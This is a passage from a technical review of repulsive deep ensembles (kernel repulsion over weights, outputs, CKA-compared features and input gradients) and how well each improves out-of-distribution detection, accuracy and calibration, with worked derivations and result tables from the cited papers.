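It also can't make distances between weights informative. For FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, D'Angelo and Fortuin trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 units, or about 100,000 weights each. They drew every starting weight from a standard normal distribution. The distance between two such networks averages about 447, with a standard deviation of about 1, because random differences in so many coordinates average out. With 50 members and the median heuristic, nearly all kernel values therefore start close to 0.02. Every other member pushes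 a given member about equally hard, whether or not they compute similar functions. The distances may vary more later in training, but two copies of one network with reordered hidden units would still be far apart.

These nearly equal kernel values also affect how SVGD averages gradients. A member's own gradient has weight 1, and the other 49 have a combined weight of about 0.98. Almost half of the total weight thus goes to gradients from other networks, in which the hidden unit at the same position may do something quite different.

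D'Angelo and Fortuin tried replacing Euclidean distance with the sum of absolute differences, which some earlier work recommends in high dimensions, but this did not change the results substantially.

### Comparing outputs instead of weights

In function space, a network is represented by its outputs rather than its weights. Repulsion in function space avoids the problem of reordered units, because networks that differ only in the order of their units have identical outputs. A network has an output for every possible input, so no kernel can compare two whole functions. D'Angelo and Fortuin instead compare the members' outputs on the current training batch. On CIFAR-10, with 128 images per batch and ten outputs per image, each member is represented by 1,280 numbers.

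The repulsive update then says how these outputs should change, but training can only change weights. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, records how much each output changes with each weight. Multiplying the desired output changes by its transpose turns them into a weight update:

$$\phi(w_i) = J_i^\top\left[\nabla_{f_i} \ln p(f_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{f_i} k(f_i, f_j)}{\sum_j k(f_i, f_j)}\right]$$

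Here f_i is the list of member i's outputs on the batch and J_i is its Jacobian. Backpropagation does the same multiplication when it carries a loss gradient from the outputs back to the weights.

The resulting weight update may not produce the output changes that the repulsion is meant to cause. For example, the model f(x) = wx has only one weight. If the repulsion is meant to raise the output by 1 at x = 1 and lower it by 1 at x = 2, the Jacobian is (1, 2), so the weight changes by 1·1 + 2·(−1) = −1 times the step size. Both outputs fall, although the first should have risen. A large network has far more freedom than this model, but its outputs still share weights. D'Angelo and Fortuin leave the Jacobian's effect on their theory to future work.

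The function-space update also needs the gradient of a prior over functions. A prior on weights implies such a prior, but there is no formula for it, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate its gradient from samples.

In a small regression problem, comparing members by their outputs worked clearly better than comparing them by their weights. The training inputs lay in two clusters with a gap between them, and the ensemble had 50 members, each with two hidden layers of 50 units. D'Angelo and Fortuin used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling from the posterior, as the reference. Plain ensembles, SVGD on weights and repulsion on weights all showed too little uncertainty in the gap. SVGD on outputs and repulsion on outputs both came close to the reference, even though they compared members only at training inputs. In such a small problem, members that differ at the edges of the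 clusters will usually also differ in the gap, but this doesn't have to hold for photographs.

Function-space SVGD, which Ziyu Wang and colleagues published in 2019, has another weakness. It averages the output gradients of all members but uses only one member's Jacobian to convert the average into a weight update. D'Angelo and colleagues tested two alternatives. One converts each member's gradient with that member's Jacobian. The other, a hybrid, averages gradients according to similarity in weights but repels members according to similarity in outputs. The hybrid gives up SVGD's convergence guarantee.

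### How Bayesian a finite ensemble is

D'Angelo and Fortuin prove that repulsive ensembles converge to the posterior as the number of members goes to infinity, where kernel density estimation becomes exact. Their ensembles had 50 members on FashionMNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. These are large for deep ensembles, but they provide very few samples for estimating a density over 100,000 weights.

A case with one weight and two members shows how large the error can be. Let the posterior be a standard normal distribution, which has variance 1. By symmetry, the members settle at −a and a, where the pull towards zero balances the repulsion:

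$$\frac{k}{1+k} = \frac{h}{4}, \qquad k = \exp(-4a^2/h)$$

With h = 1, this gives a = 0.52, so the members' variance is 0.27, about a quarter of the correct value. With any h above 2, the repulsion is too weak even at tiny distances, and both members collapse to zero. The median heuristic prevents the collapse but gives a = 0.48. The update has the form the theory prescribes, but its result depends on the bandwidth and understates the uncertainty.

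SVGD has the same limitation. D'Angelo and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that a finite set of members tends to gather on a few peaks of the posterior. One remedy adds random noise to each step, with a size and correlation that depend on the kernel. A finite ensemble then samples correctly from the posterior in the long run, as the step size shrinks, but its members at any given moment may not represent the posterior well.

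Theory and practice differ more in function space. The proof concerns whole functions and their posterior, while the experiments compare outputs on training batches and use the Jacobian to convert the result into a weight update. So "Bayesian" is a better description of the limit that motivates the update than of the trained networks.

In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) later obtained repulsion by adding an explicit regulariser to the training objective, whereas D'Angelo and Fortuin's repulsion arises from estimating the gradient of a density. The regulariser penalises differences between the distribution of members and a reference distribution. With a suitable regulariser, the objective has exactly one optimal distribution, whereas ordinary ensemble training has no unique optimum. Wild and colleagues prove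 that training converges to this distribution, but again only with infinitely many members and unlimited training time.

### Why the prior over functions matters

Even samples from the exact posterior need not disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives the example of a model class that contains only two functions, which differ at every input. A few training examples are enough to rule one of them out, and the posterior then has no uncertainty at any input. Samples will disagree away from the data only if the prior includes many functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere.

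Some priors have this property. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs depend on each other. This kernel compares inputs, unlike the one in the repulsive update, which compares members. With an RBF kernel, uncertainty starts equally high everywhere, and each training example lowers it nearby. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and there is one noise-free example at x = 0. The remaining variance at x is then 1 − exp(−x²), which is 0.01 at x = 0.1, 0.63 at x = 1 and almost 1 at x = 3. Uncertainty therefore rises with distance from the training example, as it should for OOD detection.

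Common network architectures imply other priors. A Bayesian neural network with infinitely wide layers is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture, so its posterior can be computed exactly. D'Angelo and Henning found that with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, the uncertainty poorly reflected where the training data lay. The prior uncertainty already varies across the input space, and the kernel does not behave like a measure of distance. Finite networks showed similar patterns under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. These comparisons show that exact inference can fail to detect outliers, but they used two-dimensional data and so do not show how often it fails on photographs.

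A prior that improves predictions can make out-of-distribution detection worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel cut the squared test error from 0.029 to 0.014, but it also extended the pattern beyond the data with little uncertainty, so high uncertainty no longer marked where the data ended.

A high AUROC for OOD detection therefore does not show that the members of a Bayesian ensemble are close to the posterior, and moving them closer does not guarantee good detection. D'Angelo and Henning count *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, of which D'Angelo was also the first author, among the papers whose OOD tests wrongly suggest such a link.

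Repulsion in function space allows one to choose the prior over functions directly. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) tested function-space priors in single Bayesian networks instead of ensembles. Gaussian process priors gave better OOD detection than priors on weights, on tabular data and images. On images, however, the result depended strongly on the inputs at which training enforced the prior.

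### What the image experiments found

D'Angelo and Fortuin ran two far-OOD tests, one with FashionMNIST as training data and MNIST digits as OOD data, and the other with CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN house numbers as OOD data. They scored each image by predictive entropy and by model disagreement, which measures how far the members' probabilities spread around their average. Like mutual information, model disagreement is zero when all members give the same prediction. The table shows the AUROC for each score. The repulsive ensembles in the table use kernel density estimation. The hyper-deep ensemble has no repulsion, but its members were trained with different strengths of weight decay.

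| Method | FashionMNIST, entropy | FashionMNIST, disagreement | CIFAR-10, entropy | CIFAR-10, disagreement | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.958 | 0.975 | 0.843 | 0.736 | 85.6% |
| SVGD on weights | 0.960 | 0.973 | 0.825 | 0.710 | 85.1% |
| SVGD on outputs | 0.956 | 0.975 | 0.783 | 0.712 | 84.5% |
| Repulsion on weights | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.838 | 0.735 | 85.9% |
| Repulsion on outputs | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.791 | 0.758 | 84.9% |
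| Hyper-deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.789 | 0.743 | 84.7% |

On FashionMNIST, repelling members by their outputs raised the AUROC for entropy from 0.958 to 0.971. The hyper-deep ensemble did about as well without any interaction between members.

On CIFAR-10, repulsion on outputs raised the AUROC for disagreement from 0.736 to 0.758, so the members' differences did become more informative. But the AUROC for entropy fell from 0.843 to 0.791. Since entropy combines disagreement with the members' own uncertainty, that uncertainty probably became less useful for detecting unfamiliar images. For someone who only wants to detect house numbers, the best choice in the table is still the plain ensemble with entropy, whose AUROC of 0.843 is well above the best result for disagreement.

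Repulsion may not be the only cause of these differences. On CIFAR-10, the networks with repulsion on outputs trained at half the learning rate of the plain ensemble. D'Angelo and Fortuin tuned the rate for each method, which is reasonable for comparing methods at their best but makes it harder to attribute a change to repulsion.

D'Angelo and Fortuin summarise their results more favourably than their numbers justify. They write that all their methods improve on plain ensembles in accuracy and diversity, which they measure as the ratio of average disagreement on OOD images to that on test images. On CIFAR-10, none of their six variants improved both. The three that repel weights were slightly more accurate than the plain ensemble but had diversity ratios of 1.63 to 1.66, compared with its 1.67. The three that repel outputs had higher ratios, 1.72 to 1.75, but lower accuracy. D'Angelo and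 Fortuin also write that the methods that repel outputs are best at OOD detection. This holds for entropy on FashionMNIST and disagreement on CIFAR-10, but not for disagreement on FashionMNIST or entropy on CIFAR-10. They do acknowledge in the text that the plain ensemble was best by entropy on CIFAR-10.

Calibration changed little, and not in a consistent direction. With repulsion on outputs, ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.015 on FashionMNIST and fell from 0.049 to 0.044 on CIFAR-10.

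The companion study suggests how much such results depend on training details. It also trained 50-member ensembles of the same kind of network on FashionMNIST, but its plain ensemble had an AUROC of 0.938 for entropy. The baseline differed by 0.020 between these two papers from the same group, more than the 0.013 that repulsion added in one of them. The reported errors of about 0.001 cover only repeated runs with the same settings.

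On FashionMNIST, function-space SVGD had the best AUROC for entropy in the companion study (0.974), but its ECE was 0.067, compared with 0.013 for the plain ensemble. On CIFAR-10, it had the worst AUROC (0.782) and ECE (0.208) of the methods without added noise. D'Angelo and colleagues suspect that one member's Jacobian is an especially poor substitute for the others' in larger networks. The hybrid had an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.854 for the plain ensemble.

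Adding noise to the hybrid's updates raised its AUROC to 0.890, the highest in the study on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy from 85.3% to 86.7%. But ECE also rose, from 0.069 to 0.220. With noise but no repulsion, AUROC was 0.861 and ECE was 0.065, so repulsion seems to have contributed to the gain in detection while making calibration much worse. On FashionMNIST, the noisy hybrid was no better than the plain ensemble by either score. All the CIFAR-10 networks in the study were trained without data augmentation or batch normalisation, two standard techniques that many Bayesian studies avoid because they complicate the interpretation.

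### Adding members one at a time

Members that repel each other have to train together, and twenty large networks may not fit on the available hardware. Tiulpin and Blaschko (2021), in *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles*, avoid this by training one member after another. Each new member minimises its ordinary loss plus a term that compares it with the finished ones:

$$\ln \sum_{j<k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda}{M}\,d(f_k, f_j)^2\right)$$

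Here k is the index of the new member, M is the planned size of the ensemble, λ is the strength of the repulsion, and d is the difference between two networks' outputs, measured on artificial noise images instead of training examples.

The sum leaves out the new member's similarity to itself, so with one finished member the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves −(λ/M)d². The push is then proportional to the distance, so it is weak between networks with nearly equal outputs and keeps growing as they move apart. With several finished members, the nearest one has the most influence. Because the push keeps growing, λ needs to be chosen carefully, and Tiulpin and Blaschko found that accuracy and calibration deteriorated as λ approached M.

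The term comes from a theorem about choosing a set of functions to approximate the posterior. Adding functions greedily has only a weak guarantee. The error is at most γ times the smallest possible error plus (1 − γ) times the largest, where γ is about 0.37. If the best set has an error of 0.1 and the worst has 10, the greedy set's error is only guaranteed to be below about 6.4. The guarantee also assumes that each step finds the best functions to add, which training a network from a random start does not ensure.

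In a shorter version of the paper, Tiulpin and Blaschko compared their ensembles with plain ones on ten OOD datasets, using mutual information as the score. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.88 with PreResNet164, from 0.86 to 0.90 with WideResNet28x10 and from 0.83 to 0.89 with VGG16. On CIFAR-10, the gains were between 0.01 and 0.03. Accuracy on familiar images did not change noticeably, partly because they chose the largest λ that did not reduce it on the test set. The AUROC gains are larger and more consistent than those of repulsive ensembles, and the networks were trained with data augmentation and batch normalisation. However, four of the ten OOD datasets consist of artificial noise, and the repulsion also acted on noise, so the averages probably overstate the gain on photographs.

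### Other things to compare

Later researchers mostly kept the repulsive update and changed what the kernel compares. *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (2023) cites two earlier studies, including D'Angelo and Fortuin's, as evidence that repelling weights does not improve on plain ensembles. It also criticises function-space methods for comparing members on only a small part of the input space. It instead compares members' input gradients, which measure how a network's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Members can differ in these gradients and still agree on familiar images.

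Repelling members by their internal features has a similar advantage. *Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles* (2022) repels members by the features they pass to a shared final layer, so that each member can pick up a different aspect of the data. The paper reports better accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness than plain ensembles or ensembles whose members are repelled by their weights or outputs.

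## Repelling members by their internal features

A network processes an image through a series of layers, and the numbers that each layer outputs are called features. Penalties on predictions did harm by making members disagree about training images they already classified correctly. A penalty on features can separate members without causing this disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg consider feature differences relevant to OOD detection because they hope that members with different features will disagree on unfamiliar images.

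Features have the same problem as weights, because two copies of one network with reordered channels have different feature vectors. Smerkous and colleagues avoid this problem with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score for comparing neural networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

### Comparing features with CKA

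CKA compares the images with each other within each network, then compares the networks. Suppose a layer outputs p features for each of N images in a batch, and X is the N × p matrix of these features. The Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ, contains the dot product of the features of every pair of images. An entry is large when the network represents the two images similarly. A second network with features Y has its own Gram matrix, L = YYᵀ. Both matrices are N × N, even if the layers have different numbers of channels.

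Centring subtracts each feature's average over the batch, so that a constant added to a feature makes no difference. In matrix form, this turns K into HKH, where H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/N. The score is then

$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\langle HKH,\, HLH\rangle}{\|HKH\|\,\|HLH\|}$$

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in A and B, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. CKA is the cosine of the angle φ between the two centred matrices when each is treated as a vector of N² numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect alignment (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025).

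For example, take four photographs: a cat on grass, a cat on a sofa, a dog on grass and a dog on a sofa. Member A has a single feature, which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Member B also has one feature, which is 1 for grass and −1 for a sofa. Their Gram matrices are

$$K_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ -1&-1&1&1\\ -1&-1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&-1&1&-1\\ -1&1&-1&1\\ 1&-1&1&-1\\ -1&1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

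Each feature already averages zero, so centring changes nothing. K_A and K_B have the same sign in eight places and opposite signs in the other eight, so their CKA is 0 and the angle between them is 90°. If member C has both features, its Gram matrix is K_A + K_B. The CKA between members C and A is then 16/(4 × √32), or 0.71, which is an angle of 45°.

Reordering the channels leaves the Gram matrix unchanged because each entry is a dot product, which sums over channels. The overall scale of the features does not affect the normalised matrix, because doubling every feature multiplies the Gram matrix by four and dividing by ‖HKH‖ removes that factor.

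CKA changes if only one channel is rescaled. Kornblith and colleagues accept this because they prove that a score that ignores every invertible linear change of the features cannot distinguish between networks once a layer has at least as many features as there are examples. Suppose a copy of member C multiplies its background feature by 10, and its next layer divides the matching weight by 10. The copy computes the same function, yet its CKA with the original is only 0.71. A penalty on CKA could therefore reward some differences that do not affect the output. Weight decay discourages extreme rescaling, but Smerkous and colleagues do not report how much of the fall in CKA comes from rescaling.

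(Smerkous and colleagues write the centred matrix as KH, which subtracts averages on one side only. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) and Kornblith and colleagues centre both sides. The two versions agree if the features are already centred.)

### Turning the angle into a penalty

The simplest penalty is the average CKA over all pairs of members and all layers. Smerkous and colleagues point out that this penalty barely pushes apart members that are almost the same, because the derivative of cos φ is −sin φ, which is close to zero when φ is small.

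They replace the cosine with hyperspherical energy, which treats each member's normalised Gram matrix as an electric charge on the surface of a sphere. The resulting penalty, HE-CKA, adds up an inverse power of the angle:

$$E = \frac{1}{LM(M-1)}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m \neq m'} \varphi_{l,m,m'}^{-s}$$

L is the number of layers, M the number of members, and φ the angle between two members at layer l. The exponent s sets how steeply the energy grows as the angle shrinks. Training minimises the average member loss plus γE, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Smerkous and colleagues interpret γE as a prior that favours ensembles with spread-out features. Training then searches for the single most probable ensemble under that prior instead of sampling members from a posterior.

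To illustrate the difference between the two penalties, they placed random points on an ordinary sphere and moved them for 50 steps. Minimising the cosines left the points in two clusters on opposite sides. Minimising the energy spread them more evenly and even reached a lower average cosine. The illustration applies only partly to networks. The behaviour at small angles carries over, but the dot product of two centred Gram matrices cannot be negative, so the angle between two members never exceeds 90°. Members therefore can neither reach opposite sides of the sphere nor spread evenly over it.

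With s = 2, the energy of a pair is 1/φ², and its derivative has size 2/φ³. This grows so fast that Smerkous and colleagues had to smooth the energy:

$$\frac{1+\epsilon_{\text{dist}}}{\tilde\varphi^{\,s}+\epsilon_{\text{dist}}}, \qquad \tilde\varphi = \arccos\!\left(\frac{\cos\varphi}{1+\epsilon_{\text{arc}}}\right)$$

Dividing the cosine by slightly more than 1 keeps the smoothed angle away from zero. With ε_arc = 0.01, it is at least 0.14 radians, however similar the members are. If ε_dist is zero and s = 2, the push is

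$$\frac{2}{\tilde\varphi^{3}}\cdot\frac{\sin\varphi}{(1+\epsilon_{\text{arc}})\sin\tilde\varphi}$$

The table compares the three penalties by their push on a pair, before multiplying by γ or averaging over pairs and layers. The smoothed column uses ε_arc = 0.01 and ε_dist = 0.

| Angle (radians) | CKA | Push from plain CKA | Push from raw energy | Push from smoothed energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
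| 1 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.955 | 0.30 | 74 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 2,000 | 224 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 2,000,000 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.9999995 | 0.001 | 2,000,000,000 | 5 |

When members nearly coincide, the gradient of plain CKA becomes very small, while that of the raw energy grows so large that a single pair can dominate the loss. Smoothing the energy limits its gradient, which peaks at about 230 when members are near 0.08 radians apart. As they get closer, the gradient fades as it does for plain CKA, but stays thousands of times larger. None of the three can separate exactly identical members, because plain CKA and the smoothed energy have zero gradient there, and the raw energy is infinite with no defined gradient. Random starting weights make exact copies unlikely in an ordinary ensemble, but a collapsed hypernetwork can come close to producing them.

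It is less clear how often plain CKA stalls in practice. Smerkous and colleagues measured an average CKA of 0.955 between the members of an ordinary ensemble of ResNet-18s. This corresponds to an angle of about 0.3 radians, where the push from plain CKA is below its maximum but far from zero. Individual layers, especially early ones, can be much more alike than the average. But in experiments on handwritten digits, Smerkous and colleagues were surprised to find that plain CKA and HE-CKA produced ensembles with fairly similar CKA values between members. If plain CKA had stalled there, its members should have been more alike than those trained with HE-CKA.

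Smerkous and colleagues also offer an exponential version, exp(−sφ̃), which they describe as numerically more stable. Without smoothing and with s = 2, its push is 1.6 at 0.1 radians and 1.96 at 0.01 radians, so it neither fades nor explodes as the angle shrinks. With ε_arc = 0.01, these values drop to 0.8 and 0.1, so heavy smoothing brings back the stalling. They used the exponential version for their ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so those results do not depend on the explosive growth of the inverse power.

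### Layers, batches and other settings

Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers learn similar features even when networks train on different datasets. Forcing these layers apart may remove features that every member needs. Smerkous and colleagues found training difficult when all layers had equal weight. They give later layers more weight, and set the weights of the first and last layers separately. In one small experiment, the weights of four layers were 0.2, 0.35, 0.85 and 0.05.

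Too much repulsion in the last layer can ruin accuracy on familiar images, because every accurate member has to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes apart near the output. In the example with cats and dogs, every member that names the animal correctly needs something like member A's Gram matrix in its last layer. Smerkous and colleagues tested only repulsion weights that increase with depth, and acknowledge that they do not know which layers should repel most.

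The strength of the penalty also depends on the batch size. Suppose two layers produce unrelated sets of p random features each. Their CKA should be zero, but the usual estimate from N images is about p/(p + N). With 512 features, this gives 0.80 for a batch of 128 images and 0.20 for a batch of 2,048. An unbiased estimator published by Le Song and colleagues in 2007 corrects this error. Smerkous and colleagues used an unbiased estimator to measure the similarity of their trained members, but the formula they give for the penalty uses the usual biased one.

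Changing the number of members also changes the energy, because all members have to fit on the same sphere. They suggest dividing the energy by its possible range for a given batch and ensemble size, but did not test this.

Anyone who uses HE-CKA therefore has to choose γ, s, two smoothing constants, a weight for each layer, and which layers to include. Smerkous and colleagues ran an automatic search for the small networks and tried a few combinations by hand for the larger ones. They list the number of settings as a limitation, and it also makes comparisons with a plain ensemble harder to interpret, since a plain ensemble has none of these settings.

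With the penalty, all members must process the same batch together during training. For five ResNet-18s and batches of 128 images, the penalty increased the time per batch from 75 to 163 milliseconds and the memory from 0.75 to 1.65 gigabytes. SVGD with an RBF kernel also took 163 milliseconds but only 1.13 gigabytes, so comparing features layer by layer mainly added memory, even though the penalty skipped many of the layers. With ten members, the time rose from 297 to 395 milliseconds and the memory from 1.35 to 3.29 gigabytes. Making predictions takes the same time and memory as with a plain ensemble.

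### Results without artificial outliers

Smerkous and colleagues obtained their highest detection scores by also training on synthetic outliers. To show the effect of feature repulsion more directly, the table compares plain five-member ensembles with ensembles that add HE-CKA, all trained without these outliers. It gives the AUROC for predictive entropy. Dirty-MNIST combines ordinary handwritten digits with ambiguous ones, and TinyImageNet contains small photographs.

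| Training data | OOD data | AUROC, plain | AUROC, HE-CKA | ECE, plain | ECE, HE-CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.861 | 0.947 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.058 | 0.039 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.898 | 0.927 | 0.089 | 0.098 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.669 | 0.721 | 0.089 | 0.098 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.089 | 0.098 |
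| TinyImageNet | Textures | 0.690 | 0.707 | 0.089 | 0.098 |

Entropy detected OOD images better in every row. Accuracy changed by less than 0.25 percentage points, except on CIFAR-100, where it fell from 81.81% to 80.72%. Calibration improved on two training sets and got worse on the other two. Only the Dirty-MNIST figures include error estimates, which are based on five runs.

On CIFAR-10, HE-CKA lowered the average CKA between members from 0.955 to 0.479, which widened the angle between their features from about 17° to about 61°. Yet the AUROC rose by only 0.005. The plain ensemble's AUROC of 0.962 left little room for improvement, but one might still have expected a larger gain from such a large change in the features. Evidently, most of the new differences between members had little effect on how well entropy separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

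The largest gain is on Dirty-MNIST, but entropy is a poor score for this dataset. Its ambiguous digits belong to the familiar data and have high entropy, so a detector based on entropy confuses them with unfamiliar images. Mutual information is better suited because it measures only disagreement between members. The plain ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.961 with mutual information, so changing the score helped more than training with HE-CKA, which reached 0.947 with entropy.

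HE-CKA also raised the AUROC for mutual information from 0.961 to 0.989, far more than the variation between runs. But SVGD with an ordinary RBF kernel reached 0.981, so much of the improvement was possible without CKA. Both methods raised ECE from 0.013 to 0.032.

The results were similar on TinyImageNet, where Smerkous and colleagues started each method from a trained plain ensemble and continued training for 30 epochs. SVGD with an RBF kernel had an AUROC of 0.722 on CIFAR-10 and 0.737 on CIFAR-100, at least as good as HE-CKA. However, its ECE was 0.161, it lost about a point of accuracy, and it detected textures less well than the plain ensemble. HE-CKA improved detection here with less harm to other results.

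The number of members mattered about as much as the penalty. A two-member ensemble trained with HE-CKA on TinyImageNet had an AUROC of 0.899 on SVHN and 0.673 on CIFAR-10, about the same as a plain five-member ensemble, but its accuracy was lower (59.21% versus 62.95%). As the HE-CKA ensemble grew from two members to five, detection mostly improved, but ECE rose from 0.052 to 0.098. Smerkous and colleagues used the same repulsion settings throughout, so part of this change may have occurred because the settings suited some ensemble sizes better than others.

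#### The steep energy compared with plain CKA

Smerkous and colleagues compared HE-CKA with plain CKA only inside SVGD, which also averages the members' gradients. They did not report results for an ordinary ensemble with a plain CKA penalty, which would best isolate the effect of the energy.

| SVGD with | Dirty-MNIST, AUROC | Dirty-MNIST, ECE | CIFAR-10 to SVHN, AUROC | TinyImageNet to CIFAR-10, AUROC | TinyImageNet, ECE |
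|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CKA | 0.892 | 0.074 | 0.961 | 0.784 | 0.083 |
| HE-CKA | 0.944 | 0.028 | 0.960 | 0.721 | 0.037 |

The steep energy improved calibration on Dirty-MNIST and TinyImageNet, but its effect on detection varied. On Dirty-MNIST, both versions had an AUROC of 0.992 for mutual information, so the difference in the table's first column comes from the members' own uncertainty rather than their disagreement. On TinyImageNet, plain CKA was clearly better at detecting CIFAR-10 images, though its accuracy was slightly lower.

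Whether an ensemble used SVGD affected the similarity of its members' features more than the choice of energy did. On CIFAR-10, the average CKA was 0.870 for SVGD with plain CKA and 0.816 for SVGD with HE-CKA, but 0.479 when HE-CKA was used as an ordinary penalty. SVGD with an RBF kernel reached 0.972, so its members were more alike than those of a plain ensemble. SVGD shares gradients between members, which may pull their features together and cancel part of the repulsion.

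#### Baselines from an earlier paper

Smerkous and colleagues also repeated D'Angelo and Fortuin's test with small ResNet32 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SVGD with HE-CKA had a higher AUROC than the plain ensemble for entropy (0.892 compared with 0.843) but a lower one for mutual information (0.710 compared with 0.736). SVGD with plain CKA did about as well as with HE-CKA, scoring 0.889 for entropy and 0.703 for mutual information.

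These comparisons are weak because Smerkous and colleagues copied the plain ensemble's figures from D'Angelo and Fortuin's 2021 paper instead of retraining it. Their own ensembles had 10 members, while D'Angelo and Fortuin's had 20. In the mutual information column, they also used D'Angelo and Fortuin's values for model disagreement, a related but different score. Without a retrained baseline, it is unclear how much of the 0.049 gain in entropy comes from HE-CKA.

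### Sharing the final layer

*Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles* solves the problem of channel order by making all members share the final layer, which turns features into class scores. Each member has its own earlier layers, but each channel must play the same role in every member, because a copy with reordered channels would make wrong predictions. The method can therefore compare raw features with an RBF kernel and use the repulsive update from the previous section.

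It first reduces the features to a few directions, no more than the number of members, in which a change affects the training loss most. This also avoids rewarding some useless differences. For example, if the final layer gives two channels identical weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes the features but not the prediction. The reduction tends to discard such a direction.

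On CIFAR-100, ten WideResNet-16-4 networks trained with feature repulsion reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for a plain ensemble and 79.0% for repulsion on outputs. ECE fell from 0.020 to 0.017, and accuracy on corrupted images rose from 52.9% to 53.5%. In a single ImageNet run with five ResNet-50s, accuracy stayed at 78.0% on ordinary images and rose from 40.9% to 42.4% on corrupted ones. Maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction overlapped less between members than in plain ensembles, so the members seemed to use different parts of the images.

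The method adds little training time, taking 17 seconds per epoch compared with 16 for the plain ensemble, but it needs a prior on the features. Without one, it did slightly worse than the plain ensemble on CIFAR-100. It also needs wide networks, because a narrow layer has little room for several alternative sets of features. The gain in accuracy was 0.2 points at the smallest width and 0.5 to 0.6 points at the two larger ones.

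*Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* later included this method as a baseline and found less benefit. With ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, the method reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a plain ensemble, but its calibration was worse (an ECE of 0.072 versus 0.041). The original experiments corrected the confidence of every method after training, which may have hidden such a difference. Neither paper tested how well feature-space repulsion detects images from unknown classes.

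### Differences that training images cannot reveal

A more basic limitation is that comparing features on training images cannot distinguish between cues that always occur together in those images. Suppose that all the cats in the training photographs are on sofas and all the dogs are on grass. Member A's features still depend on the animal and member B's on the background, but their values are now exactly opposite on every image. Opposite signs cancel in a dot product, so the two Gram matrices are identical and CKA is 1. HE-CKA would treat the members as copies, although they would disagree about a cat on grass, which is the kind of disagreement an ensemble needs.

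The penalty would instead reward differences between members that show up on the training images, such as how each represents the colour or pose of different cats. These differences need not affect the answer on an unfamiliar photograph, which may be one reason why a large fall in CKA on CIFAR-10 improved detection so little.

Input gradients, here of the correct class's score, can distinguish the two members. Member A's gradient is large on the animal and member B's is large on the background, even though their features are equally informative about every training image.

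*Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* introduced FoRDE, which repels members with an RBF kernel on their input gradients. FoRDE first scales each gradient to length 1, because gradients shrink towards zero as a network becomes confident. Without this step, two members could look alike just because both were confident. FoRDE then averages the kernel's similarity values over the images in the batch.

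FoRDE also controls the directions in which the gradients should differ. One version repels more strongly along directions in which the training images vary most. This encourages members to rely on large-scale patterns, which noise and blur disturb less. A second version repels equally in all directions. The accuracies with ten ResNet-18s were as follows.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
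|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 96.3% | 78.1% | 81.8% | 54.3% |
| FoRDE, equal in all directions | 96.3% | 78.0% | 82.1% | 54.1% |
| FoRDE, stronger along main directions | 96.1% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 56.1% |

Repelling members equally in all directions did not improve accuracy on corrupted images. Accuracy improved only when the method also favoured the main directions of variation, so diversity alone cannot explain the gain. The preference for those directions cannot explain all of it either, because building a similar preference into the prior of a plain ensemble on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 78.1% to 78.7%. The repulsion and the preference seem to work together.

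When small ensembles were trained on features from a large pretrained network, FoRDE had higher epistemic uncertainty than competing methods on images from an unfamiliar dataset. The paper does not report an AUROC, so this is only indirect evidence that FoRDE improves OOD detection. FoRDE also takes about three times as long to train as a plain ensemble (101 seconds per epoch instead of 31 on CIFAR-100), because it computes gradients with respect to the pixels and then differentiates the repulsion with respect to the weights.

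### CKA penalties beyond classification

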